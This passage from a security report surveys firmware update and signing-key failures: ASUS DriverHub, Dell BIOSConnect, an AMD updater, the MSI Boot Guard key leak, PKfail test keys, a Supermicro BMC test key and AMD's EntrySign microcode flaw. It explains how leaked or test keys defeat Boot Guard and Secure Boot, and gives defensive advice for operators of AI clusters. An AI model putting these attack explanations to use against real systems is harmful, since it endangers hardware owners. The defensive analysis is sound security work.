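MrBruh reported the problem on 8 April 2025, and ASUS had a fix in place by 18 April. To check whether anyone had exploited it, he monitored the public logs of newly issued website certificates for addresses that would have passed DriverHub's check. After a month, he had found only his own test site. This is decent evidence that nobody had exploited the flaw, but it is not conclusive, because a site that used plain HTTP would have had no certificate to log. In the vulnerability record that GCVE (2025) reproduces, CISA also marked exploitation as "none". ASUS's description in that record limits the issue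 to motherboards and excludes laptops and desktop computers. MrBruh disputed this because the flaw affected any computer with DriverHub installed.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1880* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a later flaw in DriverHub that let a user with few rights on a computer alter something DriverHub needed while it was validating an update. The altered version would still pass and then run with higher rights. This attack requires access to the machine, so it is less serious than the 2025 flaw.

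### Dell BIOSConnect and updates before the operating system starts

Dell's BIOSConnect, an updater built into the UEFI firmware, lets a computer contact Dell over the internet before Windows starts to update its firmware or recover a broken operating system. Eclypsium (2021) found four flaws in it, affecting 129 models and at least 30 million devices.

The main fault was again in the certificate check, though it was less crude than Gigabyte's. Dell's firmware required a certificate from a recognised authority, but it accepted any valid wildcard certificate (one that covers every address under a domain) without checking that the domain was Dell's. An attacker could have obtained one for their own domain and used it to pose as Dell.

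The other three were overflow flaws, in which data longer than the program expects overwrites other parts of memory. Any one of them could have let an attacker posing as Dell run code inside the firmware. If Secure Boot was off, the certificate fault alone was enough to let the attacker run code before the operating system started. Later in 2021, Eclypsium demonstrated an attack that combined the flaws with WPBT to put a malicious program in the Windows startup folder of a Dell laptop with all available protections switched on.

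Dell's *DSA-2021-106* (2021) stressed that an attacker would have to compromise the user's network, get a suitable certificate and then wait for someone physically at the computer to start BIOSConnect. The last requirement is a real limit that Gigabyte's updater didn't have, since it ran by itself at start-up. Dell fixed two of the flaws on its own servers in May 2021 and the other two in new firmware by 24 June. Eclypsium advised owners not to install that firmware through BIOSConnect but to download the file separately and compare its hash with the one Dell published.

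The same faulty code also handled HTTPS Boot, which lets a computer load its operating system from a server over the network. The owner chooses which certificate authority the firmware trusts, but the firmware accepted any certificate from that authority, whichever site it was for. If the authority was a commercial one that issues certificates to the public, almost anyone could have obtained a certificate the firmware would accept.

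### A similar fault in AMD's updater in 2026

In January 2026, MrBruh examined an AMD update program, which he describes in *The RCE that AMD wouldn’t fix*. The program fetched its list of updates over HTTPS, but the list pointed to programs at plain HTTP addresses. The updater ran whatever it downloaded without checking for a signature. Eclypsium had found nearly the same combination at Gigabyte three years earlier.

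AMD's bug bounty programme closed his report the same day because its rules exclude attacks that depend on a position on the network path. That is a poor exclusion for an updater, because spying groups have often attacked from that position. AMD reconsidered after his post drew attention online. In June 2026, 124 days after his report, AMD (2026) published a bulletin that confirmed the lack of signature verification and listed three affected products: Ryzen Master, µProf and AMD Management Console. µProf is the most likely of the three to be found near a cluster, because developers use it to measure how programs perform on AMD's server processors as well as on PCs.

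AMD told MrBruh that the new versions use HTTPS and verify signatures. He confirmed that they use HTTPS but found only a CRC-32 check on the downloaded file. CRC-32 is a checksum for catching accidental damage. It uses no secret key, and anyone can adjust a malicious file until its checksum matches, so a match doesn't prove who made the file. If he is right, HTTPS is the only real protection AMD added.

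The old updater may have been safe by accident, because it crashed when AMD's server redirected it to the update list's new address. MrBruh pointed out that the crash would also stop the updater from fetching its own fix, and he advised owners to uninstall AMD's software and download new versions by hand.

### How servers receive firmware instead

These are mostly PC products. Dell's list of affected models includes laptops, desktops and workstations but no servers. The Stack wrote that the affected Gigabyte boards were in servers as well as desktops, but the models it lists are desktop and workstation boards. Most AI clusters also run Linux, which, unlike Windows, doesn't run programs that firmware offers through WPBT. A cluster's main exposure is probably through the PC an administrator uses to manage it, which may have one of these updaters and hold the passwords for the servers' BMCs.

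Operators usually send new firmware to servers, which don't fetch it themselves. For the DGX B200, the operator downloads a package from NVIDIA's support portal and sends it to the BMC, using either an NVIDIA command-line tool or Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers over a network. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* also describes a separate activation step after installation. For its GB200 racks, NVIDIA offers an update function in its cluster management software, BCM 11, and supplies packages for the compute trays, network cards, switches and power shelves.

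Operators can also update some components from within the operating system. One Linux tool for this is fwupd, which TechSpot mentions as a way to check for recent Secure Boot fixes. Of these methods, it is the most like a PC updater because it can download firmware from an online catalogue, so an operator would want to know how it checks its downloads.

Administrators who send firmware to servers by hand avoid the unattended download that made Gigabyte's flaw so easy to reach, but they still need to check the connection. BMCs often start out with a certificate that no recognised authority has issued. Cisco, for example, warns buyers of one of its rack servers that a factory or self-signed certificate may cause a browser warning when they first log in. Administrators who see such warnings every day learn to click past them or turn off certificate checking.

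NVIDIA's own instructions for updating the BMC on a BlueField network card give a sample command with an option that skips the certificate check. The command also sends the BMC's administrator password. An attacker on the management network who posed as the BMC could collect that password and then send firmware to the real BMC. Operators can prevent this by installing their own certificates on the BMCs, leaving the check on, and isolating the management network.

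A BMC could also have the DriverHub problem. If it accepts any image with the vendor's signature, it is open to rollback, and it might also accept an image that the vendor signed for a different purpose. Eclypsium's advice to Dell customers also applies when an operator downloads an image from the vendor's portal. Comparing the file's hash with a published one takes little effort, but it helps only if the attacker doesn't control the source of the published hash.

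A mistake at this stage also spreads further than on a PC. NVIDIA's tool can update a whole list of machines, so one bad package could reach an entire cluster in an afternoon. If the operator misses it, the last safeguard is the signature check on each device. Researchers have got altered images past that check on Supermicro's BMCs.

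## The MSI breach and the leaked Intel Boot Guard keys

Gigabyte's and AMD's updaters were unsafe because they didn't check signatures properly. Even a correct check fails if someone else gets the vendor's signing key, as happened to the Taiwanese hardware maker MSI in 2023. A ransomware gang published private keys that MSI used to sign its firmware. Some were for Boot Guard, Intel's check on the first part of the UEFI firmware. MSI can't replace those keys on computers it has already sold.

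### The extortion

Money Message, then a new gang, attacked MSI in March 2023. According to Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* (2023), the gang claimed to have taken 1.5 terabytes of data, including firmware, source code and databases, and demanded $4 million.

MSI confirmed the attack in early April but gave few details. Tom's Hardware's *MSI Confirms Cyberattack, Advises Caution With Firmware* quotes MSI's statement that the attack hit "part of its information systems". HKCERT's *MSI confirms security breach following ransomware attack claims* adds that the company saw no significant effect on its finances or operations.

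Sophos' *Attention gamers! Motherboard maker MSI admits to breach, issues rogue firmware alert* quoted the gang's early boast that it had private keys, and noted that MSI would neither confirm nor deny what the gang had taken. MSI did tell customers to download firmware only from its official website. A company that was sure its keys were safe would have had less reason to give this warning, because a signature check should reject a forged update from any source.

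Money Message then said that MSI had decided not to pay, as Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* (2023) reported, and started publishing the data. By early May the source code for MSI's motherboard firmware was on the gang's website. The firmware security company Binarly examined the code, and on 5 May its chief executive, Alex Matrosov, announced that it contained private keys. Paying would not have made the keys safe again, since MSI would have had only the gang's word that no copies remained.

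### How Boot Guard checks the firmware

A flash chip on the motherboard holds the UEFI firmware, and write protection normally stops unauthorised software from changing it. Boot Guard is meant for cases where an attacker has bypassed that protection. The *Intel® Boot Guard* chapter of TianoCore's *Understanding the UEFI Secure Boot Chain* (2019), a guide for firmware developers that carries an Intel copyright notice, outlines how Boot Guard works. Binarly's *Leaked Intel Boot Guard Keys* (2022) adds details that the company's researchers worked out themselves.

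The computer's manufacturer has two key pairs. It uses its root key to sign a short file called the key manifest, and its boot policy key to sign another file, the boot policy manifest. Both files are in the flash chip alongside the firmware. When the computer starts, the checks run in this order:

1. The processor loads a small module that Intel wrote and signed. Microcode, the processor's own lowest-level code, verifies Intel's signature.
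2. The module reads the hash of the manufacturer's public root key from permanent fuses in the chipset.
3. The module reads the key manifest. It checks that the public root key supplied with the manifest matches the fused hash, and then uses that key to verify the manifest's signature. The key manifest contains the hash of the public boot policy key.
4. The module reads the boot policy manifest, checks that its public key matches the hash in the key manifest, and verifies its signature. The boot policy manifest contains the hash of the initial boot block, the first piece of the manufacturer's firmware to run.
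5. The module hashes the initial boot block and compares the result with the hash in the boot policy manifest. If they match, the processor runs the block.

Boot Guard verifies only the initial boot block, because checking the whole firmware image would take too long. That block must then verify the rest, using whatever method the manufacturer chooses.

If an attacker replaces the initial boot block *B* with an altered version *B′*, the comparison in step 5 fails because the boot policy manifest *P* still contains *H*(*B*). The attacker can put *H*(*B′*) into the manifest, but then its signature no longer verifies and step 4 fails. The attacker cannot sign the altered manifest without the private boot policy key.

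An attacker who has that key, *sk*, can sign the edited manifest *P′*:

$$s' = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, H(P'))$$

The first three steps give the same result as before because the attacker hasn't changed Intel's module, the fuses or the key manifest. Step 4 now succeeds because the signature is genuine, and step 5 succeeds because *P′* contains the hash of *B′*.

The later checks depend on *B′*, so the attacker can remove the code that verifies the rest of the firmware and then alter that firmware too. That firmware enforces Secure Boot, so the attacker can make Secure Boot approve any boot loader. Someone who sees that Boot Guard and Secure Boot are both switched on would have no reason to suspect anything.

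### Why MSI can't replace the root key

Boot Guard lets a manufacturer replace a leaked boot policy key. The manufacturer can create a new key, put its hash into a new key manifest, sign the manifest with the root key and send everything out as a firmware update. Binarly explains that this is one purpose of the key manifest. The manifest also lets a manufacturer use different boot policy keys for different models.

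The old key manifest still has a valid signature, though, so an attacker could restore it and keep using the leaked key unless the computer rejects it. This is a form of rollback. Both manifests have version or revocation fields that seem meant to prevent it.

A leaked root key is much worse. The hash of a new root key won't match the fuses in computers the manufacturer has already sold, so those computers will reject any firmware that relies on the new key. Changing the boot policy key doesn't help either, because a thief with the root key can sign a key manifest for their own boot policy key. Binarly concluded that machines in this position "should be considered as Boot Guard disabled systems".

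The permanent fuses also stop attackers from installing their own key, and the guidelines in *Intel® Boot Guard* require that nobody can disable the mechanism once it is on. An owner who wanted a new root key would need a new motherboard. MSI could burn a new hash into future boards, but it might then have to publish separate firmware for old and new boards of the same model.

Cooper and colleagues recommended something close to having a root key above the boot policy key, but this helps only if the company keeps the root key somewhere safer than the boot policy key. A manufacturer needs its Boot Guard root key only when it approves a boot policy key, so it could keep the root key in a hardware security module that is rarely connected to anything. The source code stolen from MSI included both kinds of key. John Bambenek of the security company Netenrich told Dark Reading that companies should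 keep private keys separate from code as far as possible.

MSI was not unusually careless for the industry. In slides for a 2025 conference, Matrosov and Pagani list private keys that companies had stored unencrypted or encrypted with easily guessed passwords. In 2022 Binarly also found that Lenovo used a single key for both manifests on some ThinkCentre and IdeaCentre computers, so a leak of the boot policy key would also leak the root key.

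### Which keys leaked

The MSI files contained three kinds of firmware key. These are the totals that Matrosov and Pagani gave in 2025:

| Leaked keys | What they sign | Devices affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Boot Guard keys | The manifests that the computer checks at power-on | 116 MSI devices |
| 27 image-signing keys | Firmware update files | 57 MSI products |
| 1 Intel OEM key | Boot policy manifests, some other firmware, and permissions for debugging | 14 devices from several makers |

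The image-signing keys are used to verify firmware updates, which is a separate check from Boot Guard. Eclypsium's *The Keys to the Kingdom and the Intel Boot Process* explains that firmware already on a computer verifies an update file before writing it to the flash chip. Boot Guard checks what is on the chip each time the computer starts. Matrosov told BleepingComputer that someone with an image-signing key could deliver malicious firmware through MSI's normal update tools.

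If the Boot Guard keys for that model are still secret, an altered initial boot block would get onto the chip but fail the Boot Guard check at the next start. Computers are most exposed if both kinds of key leaked for their model, because an attacker could use the image-signing key to get past the update check and the Boot Guard keys to get past the check at power-on. Binarly's totals don't show how many models this applies to, but the number can't be more than the 57 with a leaked image-signing key.

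The image-signing keys should be easier for MSI to replace because the matching public keys are part of the firmware, so an update can change them. This protects only the owners who install that update.

The "OEM" in the remaining key's name stands for original equipment manufacturer, the company that makes the computer. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) describes the key as a debug key that is more powerful than a Boot Guard key. It can sign the boot policy manifest, firmware for power management and sensors, and tokens that unlock debugging. With debugging unlocked, someone can control the processor's execution through a USB port.

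Binarly found the same key in ASUS source code and on devices from HP, Lenovo, AOPEN, CompuLab and Star Labs. It thought this might be a leftover pre-production key, which finished hardware should not accept. The key belongs to two Intel platforms, which Binarly abbreviates as BXT and GLK. Both use low-power chips, so the key is unlikely to matter for an AI server's main processors.

Reports differ on how many products had leaked Boot Guard keys. Matrosov first gave 166 in a tweet quoted by TechPowerUp, but BleepingComputer reported that Binarly's published list had 116 MSI devices, and most news reports used that figure. SC Media's *MSI breach-related Intel Boot Guard private key leak under investigation* gives 166 in its summary of the BleepingComputer article, so BleepingComputer probably corrected its text later. Binarly repeated 166 in July 2023 and then gave 116 in 2025. The lower figure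 is more reliable because it comes from a list of devices, and the higher one is probably a typing error that Binarly copied from the tweet.

Matrosov's announcement that an "Intel OEM private key" had leaked also caused confusion about whose key it was. Readers commenting on ServeTheHome's *Intel BootGuard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked* (2023) asked why MSI had access to Intel's private keys. Intel told the site on 8 May that system manufacturers generate the Boot Guard OEM keys and that "these are not Intel signing keys". A leak of the key that signs Intel's own module could have caused damage far beyond MSI's customers, but none of the reports suggests that this key leaked.

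### The LC/FC and Clevo leaks

Boot Guard keys had already leaked once before the MSI breach, and they leaked again two years after it:

| Leak | How the keys got out | Boot Guard keys | Where Binarly found them in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC/FC, 2022 | Someone posted them on GitHub | 5 | 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel |
| MSI, 2023 | A ransomware gang published them | 4 | 116 MSI devices |
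| Clevo, 2025 | Clevo included them in an update package | 2 | 15 firmware images |

In autumn 2022, a GitHub user called LCFCASD published 6 gigabytes of firmware code for computers with Intel's Alder Lake processors. The username resembles the name of LC/FC, a company that builds laptops for Lenovo. The code included Intel's reference code, which manufacturers adapt for their own products, and Lenovo's version. Matrosov and Pagani write that it is still unclear whether the leak was a mistake or an attack.

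In a response quoted in CNCF's *Intel’s Alder Lake BIOS leaked*, Intel said it didn't expect new vulnerabilities because it doesn't rely on keeping its code secret. That answer is reasonable for source code but not for private keys, which have to stay secret.

In November 2022 Binarly reported that root and boot policy keys for four product lines had leaked. It searched all of Lenovo's public firmware and found no devices that used them. The surrounding code had a debug setting, so Binarly thought the keys were for development and wrote that "most likely we will never see such devices in the wild". By July 2023 it had found one of the keys on devices from two other companies, Intel and Supermicro, and by 2025 it had counted 47 affected products.

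Binarly had never seen two manufacturers with the same Boot Guard key. It suggested that Intel might be generating keys for manufacturers, which would contradict Intel's statement from May. Another possibility is that both companies started from the same reference code and kept its example key, much as several manufacturers did with Secure Boot test keys in the PKfail case. The debug setting fits this explanation a little better, but the published evidence is inconclusive.

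Supermicro told ServeTheHome on 9 May 2023 that, based on its review so far, the MSI leak did not affect its products, but Binarly's July article names Supermicro among the companies affected. The two accounts are mostly compatible, because Matrosov and Pagani's 2025 article connects Supermicro only with the LC/FC keys. Supermicro may have been right that it didn't use MSI's keys, while some of its products relied on a key that had leaked eight months earlier.

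The Supermicro devices are more of a concern for AI clusters than the MSI ones because Supermicro is a major server maker, whereas TechPowerUp describes the machines on Binarly's MSI list as gaming laptops and mobile workstations. Intel (2024) confirms that manufacturers use Boot Guard on servers as well as PCs, and Supermicro's *Security Center* lists it among the security features of recent server families. Binarly's articles don't say which Supermicro models had the leaked key or whether they were servers.

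Clevo, which makes laptops that other companies sell under their own names, exposed its private keys in an update package, without any break-in. A user on Win-Raid, a forum for firmware enthusiasts, posted about the keys, and Thierry Laurion alerted Binarly in March 2025. According to Matrosov and Pagani, the package also held user manuals and internal tools. One program in the package contained both the root key and the boot policy key.

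Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* lists 15 firmware images that depend on those keys. Twelve are for Gigabyte laptops, one is for an XPG laptop and two have only a generic notebook name. Matrosov and Pagani's article attributes all 15 to Gigabyte. The newest image dates from February 2025, a month before Laurion's report.

Seven months after that report, owners still had little guidance. CERT Coordination Center's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025) notes that Clevo had reportedly withdrawn the package but hadn't announced a remedy. The centre, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, had contacted 25 organisations. By 16 October 2025, it listed seven as unaffected and the other 18 as unknown. Those 18 included Clevo and Gigabyte, although the centre had notified Gigabyte in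 March.

An owner therefore can't judge the risk from the computer's brand. Gigabyte laptop buyers depended on how well Clevo protected its keys, and some Supermicro customers depended on a key that leaked with Lenovo firmware.

### What an attacker still needs

An attacker with a leaked Boot Guard key still needs enough access to a computer to write altered firmware to its flash chip. In its note on Clevo, the CERT Coordination Center gives two ways to do this, physical access and a privileged software update mechanism. Binarly gives a flaw in the chip's write protection as another example. Boot Guard was the safeguard against altered firmware in these situations, so the leak removes that safeguard but leaves the barriers to writing to the chip in place.

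Physical access is easier to get than it may sound, because a courier, a repair shop or a previous owner may have a machine to themselves for hours. On a server, an attacker might also be able to install UEFI firmware through the BMC, as administrators do. A server with a separate root-of-trust chip, like NVIDIA's DGX B200, has some extra protection, because a leaked Boot Guard key wouldn't defeat that chip's check if the chip uses a different key.

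The attacker also needs malicious firmware that works on the particular model. Writing it takes skill, although Money Message made this easier for MSI's products by publishing the source code. BleepingComputer expected the keys to be useless to most criminals, but noted that capable attackers had used malicious UEFI firmware before, in the CosmicStrand case.

Bud Broomhead of the security company Viakoo told Dark Reading that the threat to MSI devices was relatively low because an attack would take so many steps. Bambenek, also speaking to Dark Reading, warned that stolen signing keys usually lead to incidents for years. Both could be right, since an attack is difficult but remains possible for as long as anyone uses the boards. Broomhead's view is probably the better guide for ordinary laptop owners, but Bambenek's deserves more weight from operators of AI clusters, which are more attractive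 targets.

The Clevo leak also has a high severity rating but a low estimated chance of exploitation. Tenable's *CVE-2025-11577* (2025) lists a severity of 7.6 out of 10, which assumes the attacker has physical access. It lists an EPSS score of 0.00017, which means an estimated chance of about one in 6,000 that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days.

Neither the Binarly articles nor the CERT Coordination Center's note mentions an attack that used any of the leaked keys. This is only weak evidence that there has been none, because Boot Guard accepts firmware signed with a leaked key like any other, and the signature doesn't show who signed the firmware. To notice altered firmware, someone would have to compare the chip's contents with the manufacturer's published firmware.

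Binarly compared the firmware images on MSI's website with earlier releases, looking for changes that neither MSI nor its suppliers would have made, and concluded in July 2023 that the intruders had not planted malicious code. It is therefore unlikely that MSI's own servers distributed altered files to customers, as ASUS's did in ShadowHammer. The comparison can't rule out that someone has since signed malicious firmware elsewhere and installed it on a few chosen machines.

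### Leaked keys in newer firmware

Matrosov and Pagani scanned Binarly's firmware collection and found that the share of images with a leaked Boot Guard key peaked around 2023. They linked the peak to the LC/FC and MSI leaks. The affected MSI models had fairly new processors at the time, from Intel's 11th to 13th generations, and new models tend to get the most updates, so the peak doesn't mean that manufacturers started using the keys after they leaked.

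Some firmware images from 2025 still used the older leaked keys, and how serious this is depends on which computers the images were for. Updates for old boards have to use the old keys, but a manufacturer that used a leaked key on a new model could have avoided it by burning a different hash into the fuses. The published results give only the share of firmware images for each year, so they don't separate the two cases or show how many affected computers are in use.

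At the RSA security conference in 2025, Matrosov and Pagani advised people to keep their UEFI firmware up to date, which they admitted was "one of the few things you can actually do". An update can't remove a leaked root key, but it can fix flaws that would let an attacker write to the flash chip. These machines now rely on that write protection to keep out malicious firmware, because Boot Guard no longer does.

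Owners can also check whether a computer depends on a key known to have leaked. The public halves of the Boot Guard keys are stored uncompressed in the firmware image, so a simple search will find them, and Binarly has published free detection rules. An operator could search a server model's firmware before ordering any. If the search finds a leaked root key, no later update will repair Boot Guard on that hardware, and the operator would do better to buy something else.

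## Test and example keys shipped in real products

Money Message had to break into MSI to get the company's signing keys, but other companies have shipped products that trusted a test key or an example key from a published document. These products were unsafe or at risk from the day they shipped, and an outsider could have found out why by examining one closely enough. The largest case, PKfail, concerns the key at the top of Secure Boot's key hierarchy.

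### Secure Boot's four stores

Secure Boot keeps its settings in four stores in the motherboard's rewritable memory:

| Store | Contents | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key | One public key, normally the device maker's | The holder of the matching private key |
| Key exchange keys | Public keys of those who may edit the two lists below | The holder of the private platform key |
| Allowed list | Certificates and hashes of boot software that may run | The holder of any private key exchange key |
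| Forbidden list | Certificates and hashes of boot software that must not run | The holder of any private key exchange key |

While Secure Boot is on, the firmware accepts a change to a store only if the change is signed with a key authorized to make it. Someone with the private platform key can therefore rewrite every store below it. They sign an update that adds their own key to the key exchange keys, then use that key to add their own program to the allowed list or remove a known malicious one from the forbidden list. The firmware accepts these changes because the signatures are valid. At the next start, it runs the attacker's program before the operating system, and the program can alter the operating system as it loads.

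Device makers need this power for ordinary maintenance, such as NVIDIA's addition of a newer Microsoft key on the DGX B200.

A leaked platform key is easier to exploit than a leaked Boot Guard key. An attacker with administrator rights in the running operating system can submit changes to the Secure Boot key stores without writing altered firmware to the flash chip. Boot Guard doesn't detect the attack because the firmware it checks is unchanged.

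### A sample key in hundreds of products

Many device makers build their UEFI firmware from a kit supplied by a specialist company. American Megatrends International (AMI), one of the three main suppliers, included a test platform key in its kit so that developers could try out Secure Boot. The key's certificate was named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK", and AMI expected its customers to replace the key before selling their products. Often one company adapted the firmware as a contract manufacturer and another sold the device under its own brand, and in many cases neither replaced the key.

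The warning in the name had no technical effect. CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that the firmware checks signatures only against the keys in its own stores. It doesn't consult a certification authority or examine the certificate's other details. One of the test certificates expired in November 2021, but makers were still releasing firmware with it in June 2024.

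Binarly's research report *PKfail* (July 2024) gave the problem its name. The company searched firmware images from all the major makers, about 80,000 according to its later slides, and found an untrusted platform key in more than 10% of them. Among images from the previous four years, the share was 8%. The oldest affected image dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024. Binarly listed almost 850 affected devices and 22 different untrusted keys.

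Some of those devices were more exposed than others, because Binarly found the private half of only one of the 22 keys. That key was in 364 products from Acer, Dell, Fujitsu, Gigabyte, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro. Early news coverage reported over 200 models from five makers. AMI had shared its test keys with many business partners, so an unknown number of people may hold the other private keys, but nobody has reported finding them in public.

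The leaked key protected both gaming laptops and server motherboards. Binarly's list includes Gigabyte's G292, G482 and G492 GPU servers, with firmware released a month before the report. Fujitsu told CERT/CC that its affected products were data centre servers. An operator of AI machines could easily have bought one of these servers.

### When the private key became public

Published accounts date the leak to 2018, 2022 or 2023. The evidence for 2023 is the best.

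Binarly's summary page, *PKFail*, gives the earliest date, describing a leak from American Megatrends "stemming back to 2018". The company's own report shows that the key first appeared in firmware on sale in 2018. That firmware would have contained only the public half of the key, which is harmless.

Binarly's report and TechSpot both date the leak itself to 2022. An Ars Technica article, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024), narrows this to December 2022. But in *PKfail*, their slides for a later talk, Matrosov and Pagani start their chronology on 18 January 2023, when the repository with the key appeared on GitHub. The Internet Archive saved a copy on 14 April, the owner deleted the repository in May, and on 6 June AMI used a copyright complaint to remove the remaining copies from GitHub. This chronology fits Binarly's report that the original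 stayed up for at least four months and the copies for five.

Both dates may be right. GitHub shows the date when someone committed a file, which can be earlier than the date of publication, so the files could have been committed in December and made public in January. Ars Technica also wrote that Binarly found the key in January 2023, but Binarly says it found the key in 2024. January 2023 is probably the date of the repository.

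Accounts also differ on where the key leaked from. AMI created it, but according to Binarly's report, an alleged employee of a contract manufacturer published it. In 2025 Matrosov and Pagani called the incident the "AAeon leak", apparently after AAEON, a Taiwanese maker of industrial computers. The private key was in a file encrypted with a four-character password, which a password-guessing program could find quickly.

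PKfail involved a leak, but no one had to break into the companies whose products it exposed. Those companies made the mistake of relying on a key that many other firms also had, so one person's careless upload affected customers of at least seven brands.

### The warnings before 2024

Others had noticed the test keys long before Binarly did. Computer owners asked on forums why their machines had a key marked "DO NOT TRUST". In 2016 the problem received the identifier CVE-2016-5247, and Lenovo published an advisory. In 2019 the Linux Vendor Firmware Service, which distributes firmware updates, began searching the files it received for the words "DO NOT TRUST" and "DO NOT SHIP". That search misses keys stored in compressed form.

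The number of affected images kept rising after the 2016 entry, fell between 2017 and 2020, and then rose again. Binarly thought the industry might have forgotten about the problem.

A buyer could have detected PKfail by reading the name of the platform key on a sample machine, and then refused the order. This check takes almost no effort and doesn't require knowing whether the private key has leaked. MSI's customers had no comparable warning before the gang published the keys.

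AMI told CERT/CC that it provides test keys for development, not production, and CERT/CC lists the company as unaffected. AMI's statement is correct, but the company could have made its kit block any finished release that contained a test key. Binarly at first believed that the other two main suppliers, Phoenix and Insyde, had such a safeguard, because it had found only examples from 2013 in their firmware. It revised that view after users of its free checking service submitted 61 images with an Insyde test key, for devices still on the market. Phoenix acknowledged that customers of all firmware suppliers had at some time failed to replace test keys.

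Users submitted 10,095 images to the service, and 791 had an untrusted key. That is 7.8%, which matches the "nearly 8%" in Binarly's press release but not the 8.5% given in the slides and by TechSpot. Because users chose what to upload, this isn't a reliable estimate for computers in general. But the keys had spread to devices as varied as voting machines, cash machines and games consoles.

### Replacing the key, and the 2025 result

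A maker can replace a platform key with an update, but it can't do that with a Boot Guard root key. Owners can also replace the platform key, and Microsoft and its partners have released a tool to do this. Binarly's advisory warns that replacing only the platform key isn't enough. An attacker may already have added entries to the other three stores, so the owner has to check and replace those as well.

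Makers have responded unevenly. Supermicro told CERT/CC that its latest firmware no longer had the problem. Intel said it no longer supported the products on the list, which leaves owners to replace the key themselves. By January 2025, CERT/CC had received no statement from Gigabyte.

The outlook for new devices is better. Matrosov and Pagani report that the number of affected devices in Binarly's collection rose steadily until the disclosure in July 2024, then dropped sharply. By May 2025 they had detected none among devices released that year, and they suggested that the problem might be gone for good.

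That conclusion is a little early. The result covers only a few months of releases and only the firmware that Binarly collects. The problem had also returned once before, after several years of decline. The result doesn't apply to machines already in use, which stay exposed until somebody replaces their keys.

The damage one leaked platform key could do also varies by maker. Matrosov and Pagani counted six different platform keys in all of Acer's firmware from 2021 to 2024 and 154 in Lenovo's. Six keys are easier to guard than 154, but if one of the six leaks, far more of the company's products need an update.

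### The dispute over Supermicro's BMC test key

After PKfail, Binarly looked for test keys in BMC firmware. It found a certificate named "RD1 BMC Test Key - DO NOT TRUST" in some Supermicro images. Unlike AMI's test keys, this one was Supermicro's own. Binarly's *Repeatable Failures* (2024) lists 28 affected boards.

The BMC that Binarly examined starts in three steps. Code in the chip's ROM should verify a first boot loader, which verifies a second, which verifies the BMC's Linux system. At each step, the BMC may try several public keys and accept the code if any of them verifies its signature. Binarly ran the firmware in an emulator and confirmed that the second boot loader and the Linux system could pass verification with the test key.

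The ROM's own check was harder to establish because Binarly didn't have the chip. But it found several other Supermicro images whose first boot loader was signed with the test key. BMCs running those images could start only if the ROM accepted that key, so Binarly concluded that the key's public half was probably in the chip's one-time programmable memory, at least on some boards.

Supermicro rejected the finding. It said that a production system must first verify the entire firmware image with the production key, and can use the test key only afterwards, to check individual parts. If so, an attacker with the private test key would still fail the first check. Supermicro also said that it strictly controlled access to the test key and that the key met NIST's standard.

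Both sides agree that the 4,096-bit key is strong and that its private half is not known to have leaked. Binarly also agrees that nobody can currently exploit the issue. They disagree about how well Supermicro protects the private key and whether the ROM checks the whole image. Binarly considered such a check possible but had seen no evidence of it, and noted that the chip's standard ROM code verifies only the first boot loader.

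Binarly has the better argument about the key's protection. The production key appears to come from a hardware security module and is valid for 15 years. The test certificate is valid for almost 50, from 2020 to 2070, and there is no sign that such a module was used. Binarly's *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation* rates the issue as critical, although an attacker would need both the private key and administrator rights on the BMC. That rating looks too high while the key remains secret. But if the key leaks, an attacker with both could install malicious firmware that survives restarts and gives them control of the server.

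Supermicro could settle the question about the ROM by letting an independent laboratory examine it. Some doubt would remain, because a whole-image check protects the BMC only if it works, and researchers have used other methods to get altered images past Supermicro's checks. In May 2025, Matrosov and Pagani found that the latest firmware for the affected boards still contained the public test key and that parts of it were still signed with the test key.

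### EntrySign and AMD's microcode check

Processors also receive signed updates to their microcode, which defines the behavior of many of their instructions. AMD releases microcode patches to fix faults, and the UEFI firmware or the operating system loads them when the computer starts. The processor is supposed to accept only patches that AMD has signed.

A Google team found that it could forge AMD microcode updates. Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, quotes the team's explanation at length. The flaw, which Google named EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161), was in the step that reduces a file to a short value before the signature check.

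AMD should have used a hash function for that step. It used CMAC, a function for two parties who share a secret key and want to confirm that a message came from one of them. CMAC splits the message into blocks *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on. It encrypts them in a chain with the secret key *k*, mixing each block with the previous result. Leaving out a small adjustment to the last block, the chain is

$$c_i = E_k(c_{i-1} \oplus m_i)$$

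where *E* is the encryption, ⊕ combines two strings of bits, and the last *c* is the output. Someone without *k* can't predict any of these values. Someone who has *k* can calculate all of them, and can work out a block that cancels the effect of earlier changes. Two entirely different files then give the same output. A proper hash function has no key, so knowing how it works doesn't help anyone construct such a pair.

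Every processor of a given type uses the same *k* to check AMD's patches, so extracting it from one chip is enough to defeat the check on all of them. The Google team extracted the key from a first-generation Zen processor and recognised it as an example key that NIST had published in a document about CMAC. AMD kept using it until at least the fourth generation.

The researchers could use the CMAC key to defeat the check in two places, although AMD's private key was never exposed. Each patch comes with a public key, and the processor confirms that the key is AMD's by comparing its CMAC value with the expected one. The researchers made other public keys with the same value. They also made a patch whose contents had the same CMAC value as something AMD had signed, so AMD's signature was also valid for the patch.

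AMD's main mistake was its choice of function. The example key saved an attacker some work, but a random key would only have delayed the problem, because an attacker could still have extracted it from the chip. Google lists several ways to do this, from measuring the chip's power use to reading the ROM with an electron microscope. In a follow-up on the Openwall mailing list, Solar Designer suggested that AMD hadn't realised the key needed to be secret, in which case using a standard, tested one would have seemed reasonable.

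EntrySign was much harder for an outsider to notice than PKfail, because no label identified the key as an example and the team first had to work out AMD's undocumented update process. But the team needed only processors that anyone could buy, and nothing from inside AMD.

### Who could use EntrySign, and the fix

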